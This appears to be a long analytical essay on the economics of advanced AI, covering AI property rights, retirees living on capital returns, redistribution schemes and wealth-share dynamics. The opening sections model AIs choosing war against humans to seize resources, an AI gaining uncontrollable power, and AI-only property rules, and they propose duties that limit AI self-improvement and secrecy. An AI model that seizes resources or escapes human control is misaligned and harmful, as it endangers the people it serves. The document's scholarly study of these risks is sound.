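Salib and Goldstein describe a war that destroys 20 percent of all resources and that each side has an even chance of winning. Each side can expect 40 percent from fighting, so both would do better under some peaceful division. If the AIs were certain to win, they would end up with 80 percent of the original total, so they would gain by fighting only if they had owned less than that before the war. So the richer the AIs become, the less they have to gain from robbing humans, but wealth can also buy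 better weapons. If the AIs were certain to win a war that destroyed only 1 percent of resources, they would gain by fighting unless they already owned at least 99 percent.

Assadi names three situations in which his argument would fail. In the first, one AI becomes so powerful so quickly that it no longer needs an economy or fears any rival. He puts the chance that AIs improve their own software explosively at 5 to 10 percent, a personal guess based on what he calls very noisy data. In the second, AIs become so good at acting together that they no longer need property rules. He doubts this, because even perfectly rational agents hide information from one another and cannot always bind their future selves. In the third, AIs adopt a rule that protects only AI property.

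Assadi thinks the third is more likely if AIs have no rights, because they would then share a grievance against humans. He compares this to Haiti in 1804, when Dessalines ordered the killing of the French after slaves there had won their freedom. He expects an AI-only rule to be less tempting if different kinds of AI develop gradually inside organisations that also include humans.

### Whose titles the AIs would defend

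An AI that owns property has a reason to defend its own title, but whether it would defend a human's depends on how their interests are connected. Suppose humans own 40 of a company's 100 shares and an AI owns 5. If a registrar cancels the human shares, the AI's stake rises from 5 percent to 8.3 percent. The AI might worry about the precedent, but it also profits. If it had instead lent those humans money against their shares, it would lose its collateral. AIs that lend to humans would therefore have a more direct reason to protect human property than AIs that own shares alongside them.

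Salib and Goldstein quote an example from the historian Pieter Emmer that shows both the strength and the limits of this effect. The Portuguese Inquisition seized the assets of merchants it suspected of secretly practising Judaism. Foreign lenders could not recover their money once a debtor was in prison, so they became reluctant to do business with Portuguese merchants in general. The seizures hurt many people besides the merchants who were targeted, but the Inquisition kept what it took and used it to find more victims, and Emmer says the king and the nobles could do little to stop it.

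The American settlers are a harder case for Assadi, because their courts upheld their own titles while they took Indian land. He replies that expelling the Cherokees was a mistake even by the government's own standards, because it made other tribes less willing to negotiate and worsened later wars. That may be true, but the expulsion still happened, and owning farms did not lead enough settlers to oppose it. Assadi also notes that some Indian royal houses kept their lands under British rule until 1948. But the British governed much of India through these princes, so the princes were useful to them in a way that a non-competitive being would not be.

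Assadi also makes an argument that does not depend on precedent. If AIs could keep their wages, a company would recover the cost of training an AI only if the AI chose to repay it, so companies would have a commercial reason to build AIs that share their aims. But an AI that willingly hands over all its wages owns nothing and has nothing to lose in a revolution, so humans would have to rely on its goodwill. An AI that keeps its wages has a stake in the law, but its maker may regret having built it if the training cost is not repaid.

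### AIs that buy up the economy

Mowshowitz raised the most obvious objection, that AIs with property rights would end up owning almost everything without breaking any law. They would work longer and copy themselves, while humans spent part of their income on food. Defenders of AI rights can answer that a small share of an enormous economy might still make humans rich, as South Korea became rich while trading with a much larger United States. But South Koreans had labour to sell, and their own state and army.

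Salib and Goldstein worry less about the human share than about what AIs could do with their wealth, such as buying weapons, political influence or more intelligence. They argue that in their model, a moderately powerful AI without rights would attack anyway, so in the worst case rights only delay the conflict. They admit that the delay could make things worse if the AI used it to become so strong that humans lost whatever chance they might have had in an earlier war.

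Their remedy is to attach duties to the rights. An AI might have to get human approval before improving itself, stay out of arms and politics, and report how it uses its computing power. Fines would depend on how much a violation helped the AI gain uncontrollable power, even if no harm had occurred yet. Salib and Goldstein point out that rights make such penalties possible, because an AI that already expects to be deleted has little to fear from a fine. But fines work only while the authority that imposes them is strong enough to collect them.

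For the same reason, they would not give AIs several rights that people have. They oppose a right to reproduce, because copying could quickly make AIs outnumber humans, and a right to improve themselves, because humans who expected to fall far behind might stop honouring the AIs' other rights. They also oppose broad privacy rights, which could let AIs develop new abilities in secret. They take no firm position on votes for AIs, but note that foreign companies generally have secure contracts without a vote.

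## Living on investment income when machines do the work

Even if everyone, including AIs, respects human property rights, a person who can no longer earn a living may still run out of money, because her property has to pay for food, shelter and medicine for as long as she lives.

*We Won't be Missed*, by the economist Pascual Restrepo (2025), models an economy in which AI with enough *compute* can do anything a worker does. Compute is the number of calculations that all the world's computers can perform in a given time, and Restrepo assumes it grows without limit. He calls work *bottleneck* if the economy cannot keep growing without more of it, as with producing food and energy, and *supplementary* if it can, which might include crafts, hospitality and even academic economics. In the long run AI does every kind of bottleneck work, because the number of people is fixed and any bottleneck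 left to them alone would hold back the rest of the economy. People may keep some of the supplementary work.

From then on, a worker is worth the compute she saves. Imagine that replacing a bookkeeper for an hour takes 10 units of compute, and that each unit could produce 3 dollars' worth of goods elsewhere. No employer will pay the bookkeeper more than 30 dollars an hour. If the stock of compute doubles, the economy roughly doubles too, but her wage stays where it was, because a unit of compute still produces 3 dollars' worth. In the simplest case, where all work is bottleneck work, total output approaches

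*Y* = *v*(*Q* + *H*),

where *Q* is the stock of compute, *H* is the compute it would take to replace every human worker, and *v* is what one unit of compute produces. Workers together receive *vH* and the owners of compute receive *vQ*. Since *H* stays the same while *Q* grows, labour's share of income falls towards zero.

It could take a while for the owners of compute to receive half of all income. Restrepo puts the capacity of all today's computers at about 10^21 operations a second and that of a human brain at up to 10^18. If replacing a worker took 10^18, eight billion people would be equivalent to 8 × 10^27 operations a second, and compute would have to grow eight-million-fold, or about 23 doublings, to reach that point. If 10^16 were enough, it would take a little over 16 doublings. These are rough guides, because the formula describes the economy only after AI has taken over the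 bottlenecks.

Total wages do not fall in this model. Restrepo argues that a tenth of all workers could, in principle, move to an area without AI and produce a tenth of what the old economy paid in wages. If a competitive market employs them elsewhere, they must be producing at least that much there. Individual wages can still fall. A specialist, for example, loses the premium for her rare skill once AI learns the last task only she could do. The argument fails even for total wages if the area without AI needs land that the AI economy would also use. Restrepo adds that workers and landowners together would still receive more than before, but a worker who owns no land could be worse off.

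In this model, a person who does no work can live as well as a worker by owning enough compute to replace one. The 10 units that would replace the bookkeeper also earn their owner 30 dollars an hour. In her notes *Superintelligence 17*, Katja Grace similarly recommends that workers buy soon-to-be-profitable capital before it replaces them, though many have no money to do so. Economic growth alone does not make the owner of 10 units richer. If other people's compute doubles, hers still earns 3 dollars an hour per unit, and her income grows only if she saves some of it to buy more units.

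### What the machines earn for their owners

Restrepo takes the growth of compute as given. Whether that growth continues depends on the returns investors earn from it, and a retiree would live on those same returns. Trammell and Patel, in *Capital in the 22nd Century* (December 2025), argue that returns have been modest until now because capital needed labour. A third hammer is little use to someone with two hands, so when owners accumulated more capital, each piece earned less and wages rose. They cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found that capital does not easily replace labour in the United States. This difficulty in replacing labour kept the capital share in rich countries between roughly 20 and 40 percent.

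Once robots can build and operate other robots, capital can grow without more workers. Trammell and Patel expect capital's share of income to rise towards 100 percent, and think interest rates in a fully automated economy will probably be "many times higher than 5%". At 5 percent, a retiree needs 600,000 to draw 30,000 a year without spending the principal. At 20 percent, she needs only 150,000.

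The economist Brian Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, replied that a rising capital share need not reach 100 percent. (The French economist Thomas Piketty had argued that wealth tends to concentrate.) Albrecht argues that labour's share falls to zero only if machines can perfectly replace workers, making labour worthless, or if capital keeps growing faster than labour income indefinitely. In Restrepo's model, perfect replacement is less drastic than Albrecht suggests, because workers still earn the value of the compute they save even when machines can do every task. Restrepo does assume that capital keeps outgrowing labour income, but this requires savers to keep paying for new machines.

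Savers will keep adding capital only if the return covers both a reward for waiting, which Albrecht puts at 3 to 5 percent a year, and the replacement of capital that wears out or becomes obsolete. Trammell and Patel themselves cite an estimate that the chips used for AI lose 30 percent of their value a year. Albrecht adds 3 percent for impatience and concludes that the next machine must return at least 33 percent a year, however many already exist. If returns fall below that, perhaps because land is running short, accumulation stops. The capital share of income might then settle at 70 or 80 percent.

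The gap between gross and net returns matters a great deal to people who live on them. Suppose a retiree buys 300,000 worth of chips that rent for 33 percent of their value each year. In the first year she receives 99,000, but her chips lose 90,000 in value, so she can spend only 9,000 without becoming poorer. If she spends 30,000 a year and puts the rest into new chips, she will have nothing left after about 12 years.

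Albrecht's hurdle is probably too high, though. His basic model assumes that a dollar of savings always buys the same amount of capital, but the progress that makes old chips lose value also lets each dollar buy more computing. Nobody knows how the two effects balance out, and Albrecht says he has no idea what will happen to the labour share.

If Albrecht is right that accumulation eventually stops, savers' net return falls back to the 3 to 5 percent they demand for putting off spending. At 4 percent, a retiree who wants 30,000 a year needs 750,000, five times what they would need at 20 percent, even though capital owners as a group might receive most of the world's income. Small savers may also earn below-average returns. Trammell and Patel expect the fastest-growing firms to stay open mainly to large investors, and point out that privately held firms' share of American corporate capital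 has risen from 8 percent in 2000 to 19 percent.

### How large a holding has to be

Let *W* be the value of what a person owns and *r* its yearly real return, after wear, obsolescence and fees. A fixed basket of necessities costs *P* in the first year, and its cost rises at a yearly rate *p*. Both rates are adjusted for average inflation, so *p* is how much faster the price of necessities rises than prices in general.

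If she pays at the end of each year, she must set aside *P*/(1 + *r*) today for the first bill and *P*(1 + *p*)/(1 + *r*)² for the second. Each sum is the previous one multiplied by (1 + *p*)/(1 + *r*). When *r* is greater than *p*, the sums shrink and add up to a finite total, and she can live on her property for ever if

*W* ≥ *P*/(*r* − *p*).

When *p* is at least *r*, the sums never shrink, so no finite holding is enough. The table assumes a basket that costs 30,000 in the first year and a return of 20 percent.

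| Yearly rise in the cost of necessities | Holding needed to last for ever | Share of the holding she can spend each year |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 150,000 | 20% |
| 10% | 300,000 | 10% |
| 18% | 1.5 million | 2% |
| 19% | 3 million | 1% |
| 20% | no finite sum | none |

Suppose a woman has 300,000 invested at 20 percent a year, and her necessities cost 30,000 in the first year and rise in price by 10 percent a year. She earns 60,000 in the first year, spends 30,000 on necessities and has 330,000 left. Her necessities now cost 33,000, so her wealth and her needs have both grown by 10 percent. If she spent all 60,000 every year, her necessities would cost more than her whole income by the ninth year.

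When the cost of necessities rises almost as fast as investments grow, a small forecasting error greatly changes how much wealth a retiree needs. If her investments return 20 percent a year, she needs twice as much wealth when necessities rise by 19 percent a year as when they rise by 18. If she planned on 18 percent, she might not notice the difference for decades.

A human may not need her money to last forever. If her investments return 20 percent a year and the price of necessities rises by 10 percent, 250,000 pays for 20 years and 290,000 for 39, which is longer than most retirements. Even if necessities rise by 20 percent, 1.5 million lasts 60 years. A digital mind that means to live for thousands of years can't rely on a sum that eventually runs out. Suppose that returns are only 5 percent for ten years while necessities rise by 10 percent, and that the rates then settle at 20 and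 18 percent. At those later rates, an owner needs 50 times the yearly cost of her necessities for her money to last indefinitely. An owner who started with 3 million has 55 times that cost after the ten years, so she is safe. One who started with 2.7 million has 49 times, and runs out of money about 238 years later.

### What makes necessities more expensive

Food needs land, water and energy, and competitors that never eat may want all three for other purposes. Matthew Barnett, in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, an essay that the research institute Epoch AI published in January 2025, expects this competition to matter most in the long run. His formula for output, with slightly different letters, is

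*Y* = *A* × *L*^*a* × *K*^*b* × *N*^*c*,

where *L* is the number of workers, including AIs that can replace humans, *K* is other capital such as factories and railways, *N* is land and *A* is the level of technology. The exponents add up to one. People and firms can build more AIs and more factories, but not more land.

Trammell and Patel put the share of the world's income that goes to owners of natural resources at about 5 percent. If that share stays at 5 percent while the number of workers and the amount of capital grow a thousandfold, with land and technology unchanged, output rises 708-fold. Each worker's wage and the return on each machine fall by 29 percent, while the rent on an acre rises 708-fold. Scarce land therefore lowers the income of a retiree who owns machines, as it does a worker's, and raises the price of her food.

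Better technology can make up for this. In the example, a 41 percent improvement would bring wages and the return on machines back to where they were, so Barnett thinks wages could hold up or rise for many years after AI can do every job. But he doubts that technology can improve forever. Even one percent a year for 30,000 years would multiply productivity by about 10^129, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Once progress slows, additional AIs push wages down towards the cost of running an AI, which could be much less than the cost of feeding a person. He guesses that human wages have a one in three chance of falling below subsistence within 20 years and a two in three chance within 100.

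The world has about a fifth of a hectare of cropland per person. Solar panels covering that plot might supply 10 kilowatts on average, about a hundred times the energy in the food one person eats. If a digital mind could run on 20 watts, about what a human brain uses, the plot could power 500 of them. Nobody has built computers that efficient, but 500 such minds could together match what a human pays for the land that feeds her if each paid a five-hundredth of it.

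Competition like this may be far off. Trammell and Patel note that natural resources' share of income shows few signs of rising. They expect it to reach 100 percent if people eventually fill the world with solar panels and robot factories, but say it could stay low for a long time before then. Restrepo thinks AI will also help expand the supply of land and energy. Cheaper desalination or indoor farming, for example, could let the same acre feed more people.

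A retiree could therefore misjudge her future costs from the early years. Suppose she spends 10,000 in the first year on things tied to land and energy, whose prices rise by 10 percent a year, and 20,000 on things that automation makes 10 percent cheaper each year. The same purchases cost less than 30,000 for the next seven years, but almost 70,000 after 20 years, nearly all of it for land and energy. In the long run, *p* is the rate at which the fastest-rising necessity gets more expensive, unless she can find a substitute for it.

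Human care could be another item that does not get cheaper. In the interview *What remains scarce after AGI* (2026), the economists Alex Imas and Phil Trammell discuss one candidate for lasting scarcity, the "relational sector", meaning services that people value because another person provides them. A frail retiree who insists on a human nurse will have to pay a human wage. In Restrepo's model that wage has a ceiling, because machines replace nurses who become too expensive, but the ceiling holds only if patients will accept a machine.

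### Owning the scarce input

A retiree can protect herself by owning some of what she expects to become scarce. If her farm grows her food, she can ignore the price of food, and if she rents the farm out at the market rate, her income rises along with her grocery bill. If her own assets supply a fraction *h* of her necessities, she needs other investments worth only (1 − *h*)*P*/(*r* − *p*), where *P* is the annual price of all her necessities, *r* is the return on investments and *p* is the rate at which that price rises. With *P* at 30,000, returns at 20 percent and necessities rising by 18 percent a year, a person who buys everything needs 1.5 million, while a person whose house, well and fields provide four fifths of her necessities needs 300,000 besides them.

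Owning a house protects a retiree against rising rents, even though Trammell and Patel consider a cheap house to be among the worst investments for an automated economy. It plays no part in making robots, chips or energy, and most of its value lies in an ageing building or in being near other people. They point out that the price of a median American house would buy more than 400 acres of pasture in Montana. An investor who wants to grow rich might well sell the house and buy something else, but a retiree who wants to survive still needs somewhere to live.

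Land would also make it hard for a whole economy to stay in the hopeless bottom row of the table. If everyone knew that farm rents would rise by 20 percent a year forever, and other investments also earned 20 percent, an acre would be worth more than any finite price. Investors would sell machines to buy land, and the stock of machines would shrink until the return on them rose above the growth of rents. People who earn less than the market return would still be in danger. A saver whose bank pays 15 percent, while other investments return 20 percent and food prices rise by 18 percent, is in the hopeless case even though the economy as a whole is not.

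It is hard to know what will be scarce. Barnett thinks ordinary physical capital could be scarce at first, because the world's stock of computing power doubles every few years, whereas doubling the American railway network would be a huge undertaking. Owners of railways and power lines might do best for a while, and owners of land much later. Land may earn little in the meantime, and a retiree who puts everything into it gives up high returns that she could have saved for worse times. Land can also fail as a hedge if the state taxes it on its market value, since her tax bill would rise with the price even if she never sold.

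### The idle rentiers

Bostrom's idle rentiers could be poor even though their property is perfectly secure. Each might own little, and the prices of necessities might rise almost as fast as investments grow.

But such poverty would be unstable if the rentiers bought only necessities. If returns are 20 percent a year and the cost of necessities rises by 10 percent, someone who starts with 290,000 runs out after 39 years. Someone who starts with 310,000 has 10,000 more than she needs to keep buying necessities indefinitely, and that surplus grows to about 62,000 in ten years and keeps growing faster than her costs. A small difference in starting wealth can therefore lead to ruin or riches, and almost nobody stays poor for ever. The poverty Bostrom describes would last only if something kept returning the rentiers to bare subsistence. They might spend every surplus, or the state might pay them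 only enough to live on.

People who live on investment income might have children. Bostrom places his rentiers in a Malthusian economy, where the population grows until most of its members can barely survive. Grace questions this picture in *Superintelligence 18*, but her doubts depend partly on biological humans avoiding massive population growth.

If an owner's descendants increase by a fraction *n* each year and all live on the same holding, the family's costs rise by about *p* + *n* a year instead of *p*. With returns at 20 percent and necessities rising by 10 percent, a family that grows by 2 percent a year needs about 385,000 instead of 300,000. If necessities rise by 18 percent, the same family's costs rise by more than 20 percent a year, and no holding is large enough. Biological humans can limit their families, and many populations have already stopped growing. A digital mind that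 copies itself once a year doubles its family's costs each time, so a 20 percent return cannot support its copies for long unless they earn enough to cover their own costs.

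## People who start with little or no property

A 20 percent return does not help a person without savings. According to Trammell and Patel, about a quarter of Americans own nothing or owe more than they own, because they have borrowed against future wages. If AI took their jobs before they repaid the loans, they would enter the new economy in debt.

### How wealth is spread today

The poorer half of the world's adults, about 2.8 billion people, own 2 percent of the world's wealth, and the richest tenth own three quarters, according to the World Inequality Lab's *Global Economic Inequality*, a chapter of the World Inequality Report 2026. The poorer half own about 6,500 euros each on average, according to Bloomberg's *World’s Rich Own Triple The Wealth Of Poorest Half, Study Finds* (2025). At a 20 percent annual return, that would bring in 1,300 euros a year, or less than 4 euros a day.

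The poorer half of earners now receive 8 percent of the world's income, most of it for their work. If all income went to owners in proportion to their wealth, the poorer half would receive 2 percent. The world economy would have to quadruple before they were as well off on average as they are today, and no amount of growth would help those who own nothing.

The poorer half of Americans held 2.5 percent of the country's household wealth in the third quarter of 2025, according to the Federal Reserve's *Share of Net Worth Held by the Bottom 50%* (2026). They own an even smaller share of the assets that an automated economy would probably reward. The Federal Reserve's *Share of Corporate Equities and Mutual Fund Shares* (2026) puts their share of company stock and mutual funds at 1.1 percent.

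Much of what the poorest half of American households own is housing. In the third quarter of 2025, their real estate was worth $4.82 trillion (Federal Reserve, *Real Estate Held by the Bottom 50%*, 2026), and they owed $3.07 trillion on it (Federal Reserve, *Home mortgages Held by the Bottom 50%*, 2026). The remaining $1.75 trillion was about 43 percent of their $4.08 trillion net worth (Federal Reserve, *Net Worth Held by the Bottom 50%*, 2026).

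Pensions reach more people. About 65 percent of American families have some kind of retirement plan, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Incomes are up, but debt payments are squeezing more households*, which reports the Federal Reserve's 2025 survey of family finances. But the poorer half own only 5.2 percent of the money in accounts such as 401(k)s, according to the Federal Reserve's *Share of Defined Contribution Pension Entitlements Held by the Bottom 50%* (2026). These figures exclude Social Security, the state pension, which Congress can cut by changing the law.

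Age matters almost as much as class. In 2025, the median household had 33,000 dollars if its head was under 35 and 504,000 if its head was 75 or older, according to CBS News' *These 18 million households now rank as the richest in the U.S*. Most of the older households also started with little, but they had decades of wages to save from, which someone who is 25 when wages collapse would not have.

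### Whether everyone's place would be fixed

The blogger L Rudolf L argues that people would keep roughly the rank they held when AI replaced human work. Talent is now hard to buy, because investors struggle to tell who is talented and many gifted people care more about their own project than about pay. A founder with little money can therefore beat a rich company. AI workers would end the founder's advantage, because anyone with enough computers could run copies of the best one. Everyone would also get about equally good investment advice from AI, so large and small fortunes would grow at the same rate.

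L Rudolf L's second argument, like the comparison with oil states, is that governments look after people whose work they need. Since the Industrial Revolution, a state that wanted a strong economy has needed educated and fairly free workers, who could also strike. Once AI does the work, a state that spends money on its citizens has less to spend on the machines its power depends on. He accepts that governments could still pay everyone an income, and that this might take only a tiny part of the new wealth. But he fears a permanent ruling class and, in the worst case, a slow decline in human welfare that ends in extinction.

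Scott Alexander replied in Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* with eight reasons for doubt. Some depend on what he calls unprovable science fiction, such as everyone moving into virtual worlds. The one he finds "pretty likely" is that governments will intervene. If no group of AI companies is strong enough to overthrow the state, elections will still matter. Voters who tolerate great fortunes while the economy needs entrepreneurs might be less generous to "immortal unemployed plutocrats". Taxes that kept the return on wealth below the economy's growth rate would make old fortunes a shrinking share of the economy.

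L Rudolf L expects governments to be too busy courting the owners of capital to redistribute, and points out that the great reductions in inequality in the past came from wars, revolutions, collapsing states and plagues. That argument applies mostly to wealth. Elected governments have redistributed income on a large scale, and taxes and transfers in Europe and North America narrow income gaps by more than 30 percent, according to the World Inequality Lab's *Executive Summary*. So voters may well secure an income for people without property while leaving most property with its current owners.

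Alexander also imagines people turning such an income into property. If everyone received 50,000 dollars a year and investments grew a thousandfold annually, a person who invested half of the first payment would have 25 million dollars after one year. The idea also works at less extreme growth rates. Suppose returns are 20 percent and prices stay the same. Someone who lives on 25,000 dollars and invests the other 25,000 each year owns enough after four years to keep spending 25,000 a year without further payments. At 5 percent, this takes 15 years.

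A temporary transfer could therefore turn recipients into permanent owners, provided it leaves them something to save and they can buy the investments that earn those returns. People born after the payments stopped would benefit only from what their parents gave them. Alexander thinks the widest gap might be between generations, since people alive at the start would have had centuries longer to invest.

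### Who would hold the assets

In *Controlling the capital after AGI*, Trammell and Ho (2026) of Epoch AI compare the main proposals for giving everyone a stake. They rank the schemes by how much control citizens get over the capital itself, setting aside how much money the state would raise. The first column follows their ranking, from least control to most. The other columns describe what each scheme means for a person who depends on it.

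| Scheme | Who holds the asset | Who can sell it | What a later government could undo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philanthropy | Rich owners | Rich owners | Little, but the donors can stop giving |
| Universal basic income | Private owners | Private owners | The payments, by an ordinary law |
| Sovereign wealth fund | The state | The state | The payouts or the fund itself |
| Universal basic capital | Each citizen | The citizen, unless the law forbids it | Ownership, through taxes or seizure |
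| Universal basic capital with kill switches | Each citizen | The citizen, unless the law forbids it | Ownership, once it has disabled the switches |

A basic income is the easiest option to start, but it is also the easiest to end, because recipients don't own the source of the income and the government can stop paying. A related proposal, universal basic services, has the state provide necessities such as food and housing directly. This protects people when those necessities become expensive, but leaves them just as dependent on the state.

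Trammell and Ho argue that promises to support citizens need not fail once those citizens' work is worthless. Nearly every developed country already makes large transfers to old, disabled and destitute people, whose labour earns little. The rich pay because each of them expects the others to support a legal system that punishes tax evasion. This might continue for a very long time, but Trammell and Ho concede that it depends on these expectations, which a shock or a private agreement among the rich could upset.

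Private promises can be withdrawn just as easily. OpenAI once capped its investors' returns at 100 times their money and assigned all further profits to a nonprofit. Alexander thought this was about as socially responsible as an AI company could be. In December 2024 OpenAI announced plans to change the arrangement, and in October 2025 it gave investors ordinary shares and left the nonprofit with about a quarter of the company.

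Universal basic capital gives each citizen shares, so she still receives dividends if a company moves abroad. But if she can sell the shares, she can also end up with nothing. In 1992 Russia began giving its citizens vouchers that they could exchange for shares in state firms. Many sold theirs cheaply, and within a few years a small group controlled much of the country's industry. Trammell and Patel suggest that a law might have to limit how fast people spend the assets on which they and their heirs will always depend. Such a law would protect people from losing everything through carelessness, but it would also prevent them from selling shares when they see trouble coming.

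The United States has taken a small step in this direction. A July 2025 tax law provides 1,000 dollars in an investment account for every American child born from 2025 to 2028, and generally blocks withdrawals until the year the child turns 18. At a 20 percent annual return, the deposit would grow to about 26,600 dollars by then, enough to yield about 5,300 a year. At 5 percent, it would grow to about 2,400.

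Trammell and Ho give three possible reasons for the state to hand out shares instead of a basic income that people could use to buy them. People used to living on wages may save too little. Wide ownership may also protect everyone, including those who don't care how widely shares are owned, from a few owners with armies of drones. And the state may be able to invest more cheaply than millions of small savers, especially if the best firms stay closed to them.

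The kill switches in the last row would let an owner shut down or even destroy her own machines. Trammell and Ho offer them mainly to illustrate how far control could go, and compare using them to a strike. Like a strike, the switches would protect an owner only if a great many owners acted together, because a citizen who owns one three-hundred-millionth of the country's machinery harms hardly anyone but herself by switching it off. The owners would also have to keep the switches working against opponents who are much better engineers.

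### Public wealth funds

Citizens can't carelessly sell their part of a sovereign wealth fund, because they own it only through the state. Alaska's fund pays cash to residents, and Norway's helps finance public services. A fund also gives the state a shareholder's vote, and it keeps receiving dividends if the firms it invests in move to another country, where a tax might not reach them.

Alaska's Permanent Fund shows that the law can protect a shared fund without protecting the payments people receive from it. Since 1976 the state constitution has reserved the fund's principal for investments that produce income, but it does not guarantee residents the yearly dividend. In 2016 the governor vetoed about half the money for the dividend. This left the fund intact but cut each resident's payment by about 1,000 dollars, to 1,022 dollars. The state's supreme court upheld the veto the next year.

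Most governments would have to start a fund with very little. According to the World Inequality Lab's *Regional Wealth Inequality*, public wealth (what governments own minus what they owe) has stayed at about 80 to 90 percent of a year's world income for 30 years, while private wealth has risen from about 350 percent to more than 500 percent. In North America and Oceania, governments owe more than they own. Only East Asia has large and growing public wealth.

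A government without savings can borrow, raise taxes or demand shares from companies to give a stake to people who own nothing. In August 2025 the United States government acquired about a tenth of the chipmaker Intel, mostly in return for grants it had already promised the company. When a company issues new shares to the state for less than they are worth, existing shareholders lose value, including people saving for retirement through a fund. Some of the stake could therefore come from people who own only a little themselves.

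National funds would also leave out most of the people who need them. Sub-Saharan Africa holds about 2 percent of the world's wealth. Poor countries have caught up by importing machines that made their workers more productive, and Trammell and Patel expect this growth to slow or stop once machines can run without workers. A fund that owned an equal share of everything in its country would still pay very little if the country had few machines.

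### A global tax on capital

Trammell and Patel favour a steeply progressive global tax on capital. They think automation would make redistribution easier for democracies because people would no longer need high rewards to work hard or start companies. But it would also make taxes that discourage saving more harmful, because they would slow growth that comes from building more machines.

The tax has to be global because owners can invest elsewhere. If an investor has equal amounts in two countries and one raises its tax, she can put all her new investment into the other. At a 5 percent return, she needs about a decade to have twice as much there as in the country that raised its tax, but at a 100 percent return she needs less than a year. Today's factories also stay near skilled workers, but robot factories could move to an empty country, and perhaps to international waters or space.

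Large countries can pressure tax havens now because the havens have small economies. In 2010 the United States threatened foreign banks with a 30 percent tax on payments from America if they did not report their American customers, and Switzerland gave up much of its banking secrecy. In an economy driven by capital, a haven that attracted enough investment might outgrow the countries trying to punish it. Trammell and Patel hope that AI will help governments monitor one another and keep their commitments, but they call this hope "tenuous".

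Land and mineral deposits can't be moved abroad to avoid a tax. Trammell and Patel reject a tax on them alone, because it could raise no more than the 5 percent or so of world income that those resources earn, and so could not contain inequality. This objection is much weaker for someone who only wants to survive. The world's income is about 14,000 euros a person each year, so 5 percent of it is 700 euros. That is too little to live on in most places today, but if the economy grew twentyfold and the share held steady, the same tax would raise 14,000 euros a person. The revenue would also rise if competition for land made food expensive. Countries would still have to share the revenue across borders, since the best land and minerals are concentrated in some of them.

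### The state that gives and the state that takes

All the compulsory schemes need a state that can override an owner's title but won't override the new owners' titles once they have their shares.

Trammell and Patel think governments might equalise income from capital without weakening other rights, because people regard inherited wealth as less deserved than wages. But citizens who live on shares the government gave them have not earned those shares either, so a later majority, perhaps made up largely of digital minds, could use the same reasoning to take them back.

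One answer is to redistribute property once and then write strong protection for it into the constitution. But every generation would include children whose parents had lost or spent everything. Trammell and Patel propose taxing large inheritances and adding to small ones, perhaps starting with a payment to every baby. They expect this to discourage saving less than other taxes on wealth, because about half of what people leave behind is money they would have spent had they lived longer. Under this policy, the state would never give up its power to reassign property.

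Trammell and Patel therefore want ordinary people to keep some power even when production no longer requires their labor. They suggest that this power could come from an ability to do enough damage to demand a say in the laws, but not enough to devastate the world. A reader of their essay objected that the weapons ordinary people could most easily get, such as engineered viruses, would hurt humans far more than they would hurt a state run by machines, and that such a state would have good reason to want fewer humans at large.

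## How a passive investor's share of total wealth shrinks

If a reform gave everyone an equal stake in the economy and every later government respected it, the stakes would still begin to diverge within a year, because some owners would earn more than others or spend less. An owner who keeps all her assets can lose most of her share of the world's wealth as other owners' wealth grows faster.

### The share equation

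Suppose a holder earns a return of *r* in a year and consumes a fraction *c* of her wealth, while total wealth grows by *g*. Her share changes by a factor of (1 + *r* − *c*)/(1 + *g*). If the rates compound continuously, this becomes

growth of share = *r* − *c* − *g*.

If a passive investor earns 30 percent a year and consumes 2 percent of her wealth while total wealth grows by 33 percent, her share shrinks by 5 percent a year and halves in about 14 years. Her own wealth still grows by 28 percent a year, so by then she is about 48 times as rich as when she started, in a world 97 times as rich. These figures assume continuous compounding. If growth compounds once a year, her share is multiplied by 1.28/1.33 each year and takes about 18 years to halve.

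Total growth has several sources. Existing owners earn an average return *R* and consume an average fraction *C* of their wealth. Some wealth also goes to newcomers as something other than a return on what they already owned, such as a founder's shares in her own company, the savings of a young worker, or land that nobody had claimed before. If *e* is the newcomers' yearly gain as a fraction of all wealth, then *g* = *R* − *C* + *e*, and

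growth of share = (*r* − *R*) − (*c* − *C*) − *e*.

Suppose the average return in the example is 31 percent, average consumption is 1 percent and newcomers gain 3 percent. Of the 5 points the holder loses each year, one comes from earning less than average, one from spending more than average, and three from newcomers' gains.

*Decomposing the Growth of Top Wealth Shares* (Gomez, 2023) makes a similar breakdown for the very rich, separating the growth of fortunes already at the top from the effects of births, deaths, and people entering and leaving the top group. Entry and exit explain about half of the recent rise in top wealth inequality on the Forbes list of the 400 richest Americans. Zheng (2021) used a different set of wealthy households and attributed more than 80 percent of the rise since 1986 to newcomers. The fortunes of households already at the top grew at about the same rate as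 total household wealth, so on average they roughly kept their share. This is mildly good news for passive owners, but these families had access to the best managers, and the economy still ran on human labour.

### Saving and patience

If we ignore newcomers for now and assume that everyone earns the same return, owners differ only in how much they spend. Ramsey, in *A Mathematical Theory of Saving* (1928), imagined families that live forever and differ in how heavily they discount future enjoyment. A family's discount rate is the interest rate at which it is content to spend the same amount every year. When the market rate is higher than that, the family saves and its spending grows. When it is lower, the family uses up its capital and then borrows until interest payments leave it barely enough to live on.

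In this model, spending can settle at only two levels. One is "bliss", an income so high that more would bring no benefit, and the other is the least a person can live on. Ramsey concluded that society would divide into "the thrifty enjoying bliss and the improvident at the subsistence level".

Becker (1980), in *On the Long-Run Steady State in a Simple Dynamic Model of Equilibrium*, proved a version of this conjecture for households that cannot borrow against future wages. In the long run, the most patient household owns all the capital and the others live on their wages. Suppose capital earns 4 percent, one family discounts the future at 2 percent and another at 3 percent. Both save at first. As capital accumulates while the number of workers stays fixed, the return falls. When it reaches 3 percent, the second family stops adding to its capital. The first family keeps saving, which pushes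 the return below 3 percent, and the second begins to sell.

Becker's impatient families can still eat because they work. A non-competitive being in their position would sell its last share and have nothing to live on. The same danger applies to Albrecht's forecast that saving will eventually push the return down to what savers demand for waiting, because the most patient savers determine how low it goes.

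Less patient owners could fare better in a fully automated economy, because if robots can build robots, the return on capital need not fall as capital grows. The economist Takashi Hayashi explains that when the interest rate is constant, households still divide into those whose wealth dwindles and those whose wealth grows without limit. But a household's class now depends on how its own discount rate compares with the interest rate, not on how patient other households are. With returns of 20 percent, an owner who spends 4 percent of her wealth each year grows 16 percent richer, while one who spends 2 percent grows 18 percent richer. If they start out equal, the bigger spender holds about 3 percent of their joint wealth after 200 years. She would also be trillions of times richer than at the start, if growth at that pace could last so long.

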